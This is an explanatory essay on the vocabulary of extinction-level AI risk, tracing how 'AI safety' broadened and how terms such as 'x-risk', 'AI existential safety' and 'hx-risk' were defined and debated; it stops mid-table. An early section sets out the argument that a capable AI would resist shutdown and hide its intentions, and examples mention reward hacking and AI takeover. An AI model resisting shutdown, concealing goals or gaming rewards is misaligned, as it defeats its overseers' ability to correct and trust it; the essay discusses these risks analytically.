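# Terms coined to keep the extinction meaning of "AI safety": "x-risk", "AI existential safety", "catastrophic risk" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

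## How "AI safety" came to need a qualifier

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms the phrase covers. Some use it only for the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Others also include self-driving cars that crash, chatbots that insult people and hiring software that favours one group of applicants over another. The wider use is now common enough that anyone who means extinction usually has to say so. The main terms for this are "existential risk" (or "x-risk"), "AI existential safety", "catastrophic risk" and "AI notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately awkward name that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted.

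"Existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" were in use before the meaning of "AI safety" widened, and writers borrowed them. People introduced "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism" in response to that widening.

Semantic drift is gradual change in what people use a word to mean. Dilution is drift in which a term widens until hearers no longer assume its original, narrower meaning. For example, "holiday" once meant a holy day, but someone who hears it now thinks of a day off work. Few people mind that change, but many who used "AI safety" in its narrow sense minded its dilution, since they were using the phrase to raise an alarm.

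### The original worry

The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the basic case in two parts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). First, engineers can in principle build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Second, unless developers take great care over such a machine's goals, it may pursue goals that have nothing to do with human welfare.

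A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and to hide its intentions until resistance was likely to work. It would have these reasons even if it did not hate people. "AI alignment" is the usual name for work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers, or humanity, intend.

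Extinction is the starkest outcome, but people could also survive and permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), David Krueger, an AI professor who has long belonged to the community that worries about extinction, describes a slow route to disaster that doesn't require AI systems to rebel. They might faithfully serve companies and other institutions that care about profit but not, fundamentally, about people.

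Many people reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". But sceptics also need a clear name for it, if only to show which claim they reject.

### How the phrase widened

In the 2000s, people who worried that AI could cause human extinction mostly spoke of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and its first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, the field then had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Those ties were unlikely to win over computer science departments. The subject moved towards the mainstream with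 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, followed in 2015 by an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI.

Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to about this point. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), he describes it as a bid for legitimacy by people concerned about extinction, who took up a phrase broad enough to include problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash". He thinks the move partly worked.

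Krueger published his post in late March or the first days of April 2026, more than ten years after the events it recalls. It followed *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, which he wrote two weeks after a march. This was apparently the march that Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* places on a Saturday in March 2026. By 9 April, both parts were on Krueger's author page at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong.

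His example of the broadening is a paper from June 2016, and the paper repays a look because it bears him out on some points and not on others. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine-learning system. They listed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices (not, as it happens, with a car):

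- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean. This is a negative side effect.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. This is reward hacking.
- It should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot stop to ask a human about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- While trying out mopping strategies it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Preventing that is safe exploration.
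- It carries habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous. This is a failure of robustness to distributional shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose examples that don't involve human extinction. They noted that public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They argued that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The people who worried about superintelligence appear near the end of the paper, in a survey of neighbouring groups, under the heading "Futurist Community". The paper also says that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. A newcomer who learned the phrase from this paper would have associated it with accidents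 like those involving the vase and the mop, and would have seen extinction as a neighbouring group's concern.

So Krueger is right about the effect, but the motive is harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues said they chose the practical framing for precision. They also expected the same five problems to matter more as AI grew more capable, so even someone worried about extinction had good reason to study cleaning robots. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) noted that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. They added that the subject's association with science fiction had put some academics off. A wish to be concrete and a wish to look respectable would have led writers to the same examples, so the text of the 2016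 paper doesn't show which motive was behind them.

The paper also fits badly with one part of the later story, because Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness and economic effects as worthy subjects but set them aside as a different class of problem from accidents. By 2016, then, "AI safety" had widened from superintelligence to robots and other engineered systems, but not to social justice. One of their examples of distributional shift does anticipate the later concern. It describes a language model that produces offensive text while rating it, with high confidence, as unproblematic. Krueger's post suggests a likely link between the two stages, since racial and gender bias were among the main early targets when companies began safety and alignment work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

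In July 2023, Aaron Snoswell argued in The Conversation that Silicon Valley's talk of alignment was a speculative distraction from concrete AI safety issues such as "bias, misuse and labour exploitation". In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had left most of these issues to others.

The narrow meaning stayed in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field that deals with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and takes its list of problems from the 2016 paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) instead applies that list to present-day systems, matching three of its five problems to real-world cases. Häggström, also in 2024, still treated a focus on existential risk as the main characteristic of AI safety, and assigned bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use to a separate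 field, AI ethics.

Outsiders could easily miss the distinction between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Häggström gives the example of Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing theorist who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, and that he had since found out the two communities despised each other.

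### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

"AI safety" covered both car crashes and extinction, so some people split it into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", which included extinction.

Krueger has two complaints about these labels. The first is that "short-term" combined the engineering of reliable machines, such as cars that do not crash, with AI ethics, which is concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency, although the two fields had little in common and their researchers were almost entirely separate. The second, more serious complaint is that calling extinction a long-term problem assumes it is far off, and he never thought anyone had grounds for that assumption.

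Häggström came to the same view from published forecasts. He writes that as late as 2020 and 2021, people tended to measure the time until the critical breakthrough in decades. The most ambitious analysis of that period, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about thirty years away. By mid-2024, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He argued that calling something "long-term" when leading experts thought it might happen within the decade "invites confusion", and he proposed dropping the terminology.

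Labels such as "long-term" implied a forecast of when the danger would arrive, and that forecast changed. Even before it did, "long-term" could weaken the warning it was meant to give, because a minister or manager settling this year's budget could easily take it to mean that the problem could wait. A name for the danger itself, with no date attached, would have avoided both problems.

### Two researchers at one institute

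Krueger's best example of the confusion comes from the British government. In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Krueger writes that he joined as a founding research director. His counterpart was Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford. According to Krueger, Gal described his field as AI safety but did not apply the label "AI existential safety" to himself.

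Gal's description of himself would be close to a contradiction if "AI safety" still meant preventing extinction. Under the wider meaning it is ordinary, just as a doctor may not be a surgeon. The two men could both have said they worked on AI safety without learning from that whether they were worried about the same thing.

The story rests on Krueger's memory, and the official record is slightly unclear about his title, though this does not affect the point about vocabulary. In September 2023 the UK government named Gal as Research Director and described Krueger only as working with the Taskforce. The following month Vigilance Security Magazine, a trade publication, reported that the Taskforce had appointed two research directors. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the institute's chair thanked Krueger for six months of help in setting up the organisation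 and listed Gal among its three research directors.

Hogarth's report also shows how much "safety" covered by then. The institute planned to test whether AI helped people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how it affected individuals and society, whether it could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI, and how well its safeguards held up. A researcher there could spend years studying AI's effects on society and hardly think about extinction, even though it might be the main concern of a colleague testing whether a model could copy itself.

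By then, Krueger was in the habit of explaining what he meant by "safety". He did so even in a December 2023 talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he argued that nobody has a proper incentive to invest enough in safety and specified that he meant existential safety, reducing the risk of human extinction.

Switching to another word helped only temporarily. When "short-term" and "long-term" were in use, some people in the same community began to say "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "safety" and was the more specific of the two. Then companies found that a raw language model does not follow instructions, and engineers started to use "alignment" for getting it to do what people want. Krueger describes a researcher who recently said he did alignment,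 "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

He thinks people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for the extinction worry, though it also covers a larger set of concerns. He is more troubled by the politics around the phrase. He says that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss it, and that some organisations have responded by rebranding their work as "AI security". The British institute, whatever its reasons, has changed its name to the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work as "AI safety and security research".

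### The four terms in order

Two of the four terms were in print well before "AI safety" began to need a qualifier, around 2015. In 2002, Bostrom defined existential risk as a risk that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* followed in 2008, with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. In 2020, Critch and Krueger distinguished "existential safety" from the safety of present-day systems such as self-driving vehicles, and "AI notkilleveryoneism" dates from around the same time. Each term relies on a different feature to keep its meaning from broadening.

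| Date | Term or event | Borrowed or coined | Feature that should protect the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | "Existential risk" ("x-risk") | Older term, borrowed later | A technical definition |
| 2008 | "Catastrophic risk" | Older term, borrowed later | A numerical threshold of deaths or damage, which differs between documents |
| About 2015 | "AI safety" catches on and begins to widen | | |
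| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish their list of accident problems | | |
| 2020 | "AI existential safety" | Coined in reaction | A qualifying adjective |
| Early 2020s | "AI notkilleveryoneism" | Coined in reaction | Blunt wording |

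## "Existential risk" and "x-risk": a technical term with a wider meaning than extinction

Unlike "AI safety", "existential risk" came with a written definition, which has always covered more than everyone dying. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks into a grid by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal car crash is personal and "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom marked the box for risks that are both global and terminal with an X and called these existential risks.

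"Terminal" outcomes include some that a person survives. Bostrom's examples for an individual include a life sentence and severe, permanent brain injury, which take away most of the life the person hoped to have. Bostrom applied the same idea to a whole civilisation, so one clause of the definition covers annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life and the other covers permanently and drastically curtailing its potential.

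The extinction clause requires only that people cannot rule the disaster out. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terrible, but it would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover from it.

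The lost-potential clause makes the term wider than extinction. Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem:

- In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become "posthuman", meaning a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives.
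- In a *shriek*, some kind of posthuman society arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

Only a bang requires anyone to die. If eight billion people lived comfortably with today's technology for as long as the Earth stayed habitable, but could never advance beyond it, that would be a crunch and therefore an existential catastrophe, though few people would guess this from the name.

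The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is wider than "humans" too, since it can include whatever humans turn into. But Bostrom did not keep to it strictly in 2002. The paper's subtitle contains the phrase "human extinction scenarios", and its abstract includes threats that could cause "our extinction". One of the bangs is a superintelligent machine that kills the person who gave it a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator. The machine came from Earth, is intelligent, and is still running afterwards, so if it counts as "life", Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct and the disaster belongs under lost potential instead.

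### The wording of 2013, and Ord's

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) tightened the definition. It now covered any risk of the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, and any risk of permanently and drastically destroying that life's potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" usefully excludes extinction at the end of the universe, which is unavoidable and not a matter for policy. "Desirable" makes it explicit that the potential has to be for something good.

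Bostrom also defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, because a species boundary need not coincide with anything we have reason to value. It need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and permanently ruling out such a change might itself be a catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 definitions differ on whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad, although people often cite them as the same definition. In 2002, he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, then humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013, he counted every premature extinction, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value.

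The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction without a separate clause, because extinction destroys all of that potential. *The Precipice* extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, though the short definition doesn't show this and sounds narrower than Bostrom's phrase. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the passage.

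### The choices a definition must make

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions. She finds the simplest one, human extinction, too broad because it would include an extinction that physics makes inevitable, and too narrow because it would leave out several disasters that worry people about as much as extinction does. For example, a nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence farming, or a totalitarian government might use advanced technology to rule the whole world forever.

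To include such cases, a definition needs a standard of badness. Greaves uses extinction as that standard, defining an existential catastrophe as an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition works only if extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers dispute. They may give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think the world would be better without humans because humans do so much harm to other animals.

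The next choice is whether to judge an event by its actual results or its expected ones. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, the delay changes which people are later born, and a century later one of them becomes a permanent world dictator. Judged by actual results, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not absurd, and prefers to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability.

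In symbols, let *V* be the value of the future and *p* the probabilities that the evidence supports. Let *p*<sub>C</sub> be those probabilities adjusted for the occurrence of some event C, and *p*<sub>X</sub> the same for immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

The left side is the expected loss of value from C. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss needed to qualify. Greaves suggests that α could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She deliberately leaves the threshold vague because the ordinary concept is also vague about how large the loss must be.

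How to adjust the probabilities also matters. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has taken over the world and used AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows this until the public finds out. Anyone who updates on the discovery becomes much more pessimistic, so the discovery itself would seem to be a catastrophe. Greaves instead asks what the discovery would *cause*, which is almost nothing, because the damage was already done. Under this method, known as counterfactual imaging, the catastrophe is the takeover rather than the discovery.

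Another of Greaves's examples shows a problem with the word "potential", which Bostrom and Ord both rely on. In it, a dictatorship takes over the world, and there is only a 1% chance that anyone will overthrow it before humanity dies out. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has not reduced it, because that future remains possible. Yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that potential has to take account of probabilities, and that a definition based on it then amounts to one based on expected value. The definition Greaves prefers also requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes a horrible but temporary episode, such as a sadist creating a vast number of people this century who are tortured and leave no descendants.

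Greaves also has some sympathy with the complaint that many of these cases are not obviously about the *existence* of anything. The wider concept might ideally have a different label, but the paper keeps "existential" for continuity with earlier discussion.

### If flourishing machines outlive us

Suppose every human dies, but AI systems that humans built survive and live extremely well. They are conscious, they care about one another, and their civilisation lasts for millions of years. Has there been an existential catastrophe?

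| Definition | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction of the human species (Greaves's simplest candidate) | Yes |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life (Greaves's improved extinction definition) | No, because the AI systems are sentient |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Probably not, if AI systems count as "life" |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No, if the AI civilisation is a desirable development |
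| Ord, 2020 | No, if the AI systems are moral agents |
| Loss of expected value (Greaves's preferred approach) | It depends on what the evidence supported beforehand |

The 2002 entry is uncertain because of the calculating machine and because Bostrom described posthumans as beings that "we might one day be able to become". AI systems that replaced us after we died would not be us in any obvious sense. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, is clearer. It says that if humans were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the machines had far worse lives than ours. "Replace ourselves" suggests a choice, whereas people in the example may have died against their will. None of the definitions in the table makes the verdict depend on consent.

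This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the last row. The human future is worth 100 units more than immediate extinction, and an AI system is about to kill everyone. On the available evidence, its successors have a 20% chance of building a civilisation worth 100 units and an 80% chance of building nothing of value. If the AI system kills everyone, the expected value of the future falls from 100 units to 20. That 80% loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. If the successors then flourish, someone judging purely by results would say that there was no existential catastrophe.

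Greaves notes that a takeover by AI systems need not be a catastrophe, even if the systems themselves feel nothing, if they go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Under the best-known definitions of "existential risk", a person could warn about it without wanting to keep human beings alive. Most people who hear such a warning probably assume the speaker does want that, and nearly everyone who gives one does.

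### Where "x-risk" came from

Nobody has established who first shortened the term. Bostrom announced an early version of *Existential Risks* (2001) on a mailing list on 12 May 2001, with an abstract that spelled out "existential risks". The earliest citation in the dictionary Word Spy's entry *x-risk* is a headline from 8 September 2007, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Bostrom uses the full phrase throughout the talk, which he gave at a 2006 conference, so the abbreviation seems to come from the headline writer or someone earlier. The headline writer didn't explain it, which suggests that at least some readers already knew it. The "x" may come from the X in Bostrom's grid, but it could just as easily be a respelling of the first syllable of "existential".

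The term spread along with the institutes that studied the subject. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Existential risk*, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later used the full phrase in its name. In 2014 the Chronicle of Higher Education quoted Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had helped start the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, on wanting to "push this X-risk ecosystem forward". By 2015 another press report that Word Spy collected was explaining "X-risks" through the idea that human extinction is far worse than anything that could happen to people alive today.

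Thomas Moynihan titled his history of existential risk *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, and he discusses it in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. By 2022, "x-risk" was ordinary enough as professional shorthand to appear in the title of a technical paper. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, offered machine-learning researchers a guide to analysing how their work affects existential risk.

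### Slow harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that people had been imagining the danger too narrowly. They usually think of a "decisive" risk, an abrupt and overwhelming event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. Kasirzadeh added an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up and worsen one another. AI might help to manipulate voters, expose critical systems to attack and destabilise the economy, with each harm leaving society less able to cope. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived could cause an irreversible collapse.

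This fits Bostrom's definition, which depends on how bad the outcome is, not how fast it arrives. A whimper is gradual by definition. The slow disaster Krueger describes, in which AI serves companies too faithfully, would also count if it ended in permanent loss.

Kasirzadeh widens the list of causes. People in AI ethics already studied manipulation and economic harm, and Kasirzadeh hoped that the accumulative view could help to reconcile the two camps. But someone working on election disinformation could now reasonably say that they work on existential risk. Whether they are right depends on whether disinformation adds to an irreversible collapse, which is much harder to check than whether a project concerns superintelligence. The definition still rules out harms that don't lead to such an outcome, but people will disagree about which harms those are.

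### Whose future the term protects

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the field, objects to the definition itself. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that Bostrom introduced "existential risk" to describe anything that would prevent a "cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans". In Torres's account, people who wanted that utopia saw that the technologies it required might kill everyone first. Banning those technologies would have ruled out the utopia, so they tried to make them safe instead, and AI safety grew out of that project. Torres concludes that the field's traditional aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist", because success would mean posthumans taking our place.

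The term "existential risk" covers some futures in which people survive. One is a "crunch", in which people live on but never become posthuman. The Future of Humanity Institute states that permanently failing to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who wants only to keep people alive and free has no reason to accept that claim.

Torres goes too far in making the utopia the whole meaning of the term. An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would be an existential catastrophe under every definition in the table above, and people with no interest in posthumans would want to stop it. The argument for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on digital minds either. In his most conservative estimate, Bostrom assumes a billion ordinary people living on Earth at a time for a billion years, which comes to at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and he argues that this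 alone makes even a tiny reduction in risk extremely valuable. The much larger figures do rely on digital minds, and their prominence in the same paper helps explain Torres's suspicion.

Torres's argument is strongest on the lost-potential clause, which makes the term depend on a view about what the future is for. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree completely about that.

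### "Hx-risk" and the replies to it

Dan Hendrycks, who had put "x-risk" in the title of that 2022 paper, addressed the same gap in *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. The essay distinguishes x-risk, a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind, from "hx-risk", a threat to the existence of humans. A future in which humanity vanishes and blissful AI systems inherit the cosmos has a large hx-risk but a negligible x-risk. Hendrycks says that the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used both terms, and that they served to play down the harm of human extinction. The institute's FAQ draws the same distinction without using the term "hx-risk".

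He revived it because he worries about people who work at AI companies. He argues that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, then under that view it would be right to give them nearly everything. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AI systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

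Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction. But he fears that if voters decided to keep humans permanently in charge, a utilitarian might see that as a huge loss of future wellbeing and be tempted to release AI systems that could take control, even at some risk to human survival.

People replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible discuss its ideas. The post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommended the essay as a fair criticism that the movement should be ready to answer, and several commenters tried to.

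One commenter said that effective altruists are, if anything, almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. They added that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AI systems might have no wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to create a good future. They also thought Hendrycks had treated an unwelcome conclusion as a disproof, since slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of impartial utilitarianism.

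Another commenter argued that wanting happy AI successors is no reason to hurry. Even someone with that hope would have to solve alignment first, the commenter said, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not pursue anyone's wellbeing, human or artificial. Someone questioned this in a reply, since a misaligned system might pursue its own wellbeing very effectively and still wipe out humanity.

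Commenters also attacked Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. One worried that it would excuse sexism and nationalism, and also pointed to a figure in the Eigenism paper that gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

The alignment reply is the most useful for understanding the vocabulary. In the scenario that alignment researchers worry about most, a machine with worthless goals kills everyone, which is both an x-risk and an hx-risk. The two terms differ only if the successors' lives are worth living. The appeal to uncertainty doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, because the reason it gives a utilitarian to protect humans would weaken if good evidence appeared that AI systems were happy. The few people in this thread cannot speak for all utilitarians. Still, "hx-risk"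 marks a real difference that readers of "x-risk" would miss if they hadn't read its definition.

### What specialists and lay readers make of it

The written definition of existential risk has changed little among specialists. Greaves still used Bostrom's 2013 wording ten years later. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, also uses it and treats existential risk as related to but distinct from extinction risk. "AI safety" has no comparable defining text.

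In everyday use, specialists apply the term less strictly, and its meaning has mostly narrowed towards extinction. As early as 2013, Bostrom noted that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. Anissimov, in *Classifying Extinction Risks*, summarised Bostrom's four classes accurately but called all of them "extinction risks", including the ones in which people survive. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* observes that people often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction risk, and recommends saying "extinction" instead.

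In *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, Guthmann (2022) suspected that some people use "x-risk" for extinction because they want a short term. Guthmann asked for a separate abbreviation, but defined extinction risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the abbreviation would not have covered our example of humans dying and AI systems flourishing either.

This narrowing did little harm to people who had borrowed "x-risk" to talk about extinction, since hearers who misunderstood the technical term often understood what the speaker meant. But it makes estimates of existential risk misleading. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. Those estimates also include permanent stagnation and other futures in which people survive, so reading them as the chance that everyone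 will die overstates the risk of extinction.

Most lay readers have never seen the definition. Word Spy defines an x-risk as a danger that could lead to human extinction and doesn't mention lost potential. This narrow reading is as old as the earliest known use of the abbreviation. In January 2007 the Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Threats Outlook* listed only events that would kill "the human race to the last individual", and excluded any that would leave enough survivors to repopulate the Earth.

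Others take "existential" to refer to anything whose survival is in doubt. Wiktionary's entry for *existential risk* includes a general sense, a risk to the existence of any entity, and illustrates it with a 2019 article on Boeing's two 737 Max crashes and a 2020 headline about Tesla. These writers may never have heard of Bostrom, so they were probably using ordinary English rather than corrupting the technical term. Either way, readers can find a newspaper using the same phrase for a carmaker's money troubles and the end of humanity.

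Researchers who need a clear answer from people outside the field tend to avoid the term "existential risk". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording covers human extinction even if happy machines live on after us, so nobody could answer "no" on those grounds.

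## "AI existential safety": adding an adjective

The simplest way to make "AI safety" less ambiguous is to add an adjective. "AI existential safety" means keeping AI from ending humanity or doing something comparably bad, and people who work on cars and chatbots can keep using plain "AI safety".

An early and influential use of the term is in ARCHES, a long research agenda that Critch and Krueger published at the end of May 2020. Andrew Critch was then a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Krueger examined 29 directions in AI research, asking how each might help humanity survive and how it might backfire. They knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

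The phrase may well be older. Anyone who knew the term "existential risk" could easily have put the same adjective in front of "safety". Looking back in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger says only that people "popularized" the term to fight the dilution of "AI safety".

Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is a fairly concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They thought computer scientists would have a more focused discussion about such an outcome than about a wide range of speculative disasters.

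"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) treats existential safety as connected to ordinary safety. It argues that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but that solving their problems could still help later. A technique that stops a driverless car from killing people might also work on much more powerful machines. It might also fail on them, in which case the earlier success would have given everyone a false sense of security. People often leave fairness out of "AI safety" because unfair software rarely injures anyone directly, but even fairness could become a matter of survival once the governance of AI affects the whole world.

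### Why Critch wanted to stop saying "AI safety"

Critch explained the choice of words that September in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that around 2015 and 2016 it became normal for computer scientists to talk about safety, and people who cared about extinction began to use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because researchers at the time found it hard to talk about any bad outcome of their work. But by 2020 the euphemism was causing confusion. He had heard many people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally.

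Critch suggested a test for the euphemism, which was to read a paper while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, still makes perfect sense when read this way. Critch did not mean this as a criticism, since it allowed people who disagreed about extinction to work on the same problems. But he wanted ARCHES to be impossible to read without thinking about extinction.

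He also thought the audience had changed. Some researchers still asked how anyone could worry about extinction when robots couldn't fold laundry. But he guessed that at least 30% of the people he might talk to at a large AI conference would now accept that the danger could be real, compared with roughly none six years earlier. He based this on conversations with people who were being polite to him, so the figure is unreliable. If acceptance had grown, though, there was less need for a euphemism.

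In later forum comments, collected under *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch gave another reason. He called "AI safety" a "glomarization", a word for refusing to confirm or deny something, named after a ship the CIA would not discuss. He had made ARCHES explicitly about existential risk because he did not think the risk was a distant problem people could put off. He also wanted a cause that people could support without joining effective altruism or any other small movement.

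Critch did not want people to use the new term to look down on others' work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he warned against getting angry with researchers who worry about unfair lending. They were also trying to get computer scientists to admit that their products could do harm, and he thought attacking them would slow that effort.

### The definitions of November 2020

In that interview, Critch used "existential safety" strictly for preventing human extinction. He knew that Bostrom's "existential risk" was wider, but he expected computer scientists to strongly dislike anything vague, and "are humans there or not?" is a fairly clear question. For other very large dangers, such as a totalitarian regime that lasts forever, he preferred "societal-scale risk". People could then work on preventing such a regime without first agreeing whether it would be worse than extinction.

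Two months later, on 19 November, he widened the term in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". He acknowledged that this was a bit more general than the definition in ARCHES. It also brings back the argument he had hoped to avoid, because applying it requires deciding whether the permanent regime is as bad as extinction.

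Critch defined the neighbouring terms as well:

- *AI safety* is getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from car crashes to superintelligence. Existential safety is an extreme special case of it.
- *AI ethics* is about the principles that AI developers and systems should follow.
- *AI alignment* is getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. In "intent alignment" the system tries to do it, and in "impact alignment" it succeeds.

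Here is how three tasks come out under these definitions.

| Task | AI existential safety | AI safety | AI ethics | AI alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a chatbot from insulting people | No | Only if an insult counts as a risk | Yes | Yes, if its user or owner wants it to be polite |
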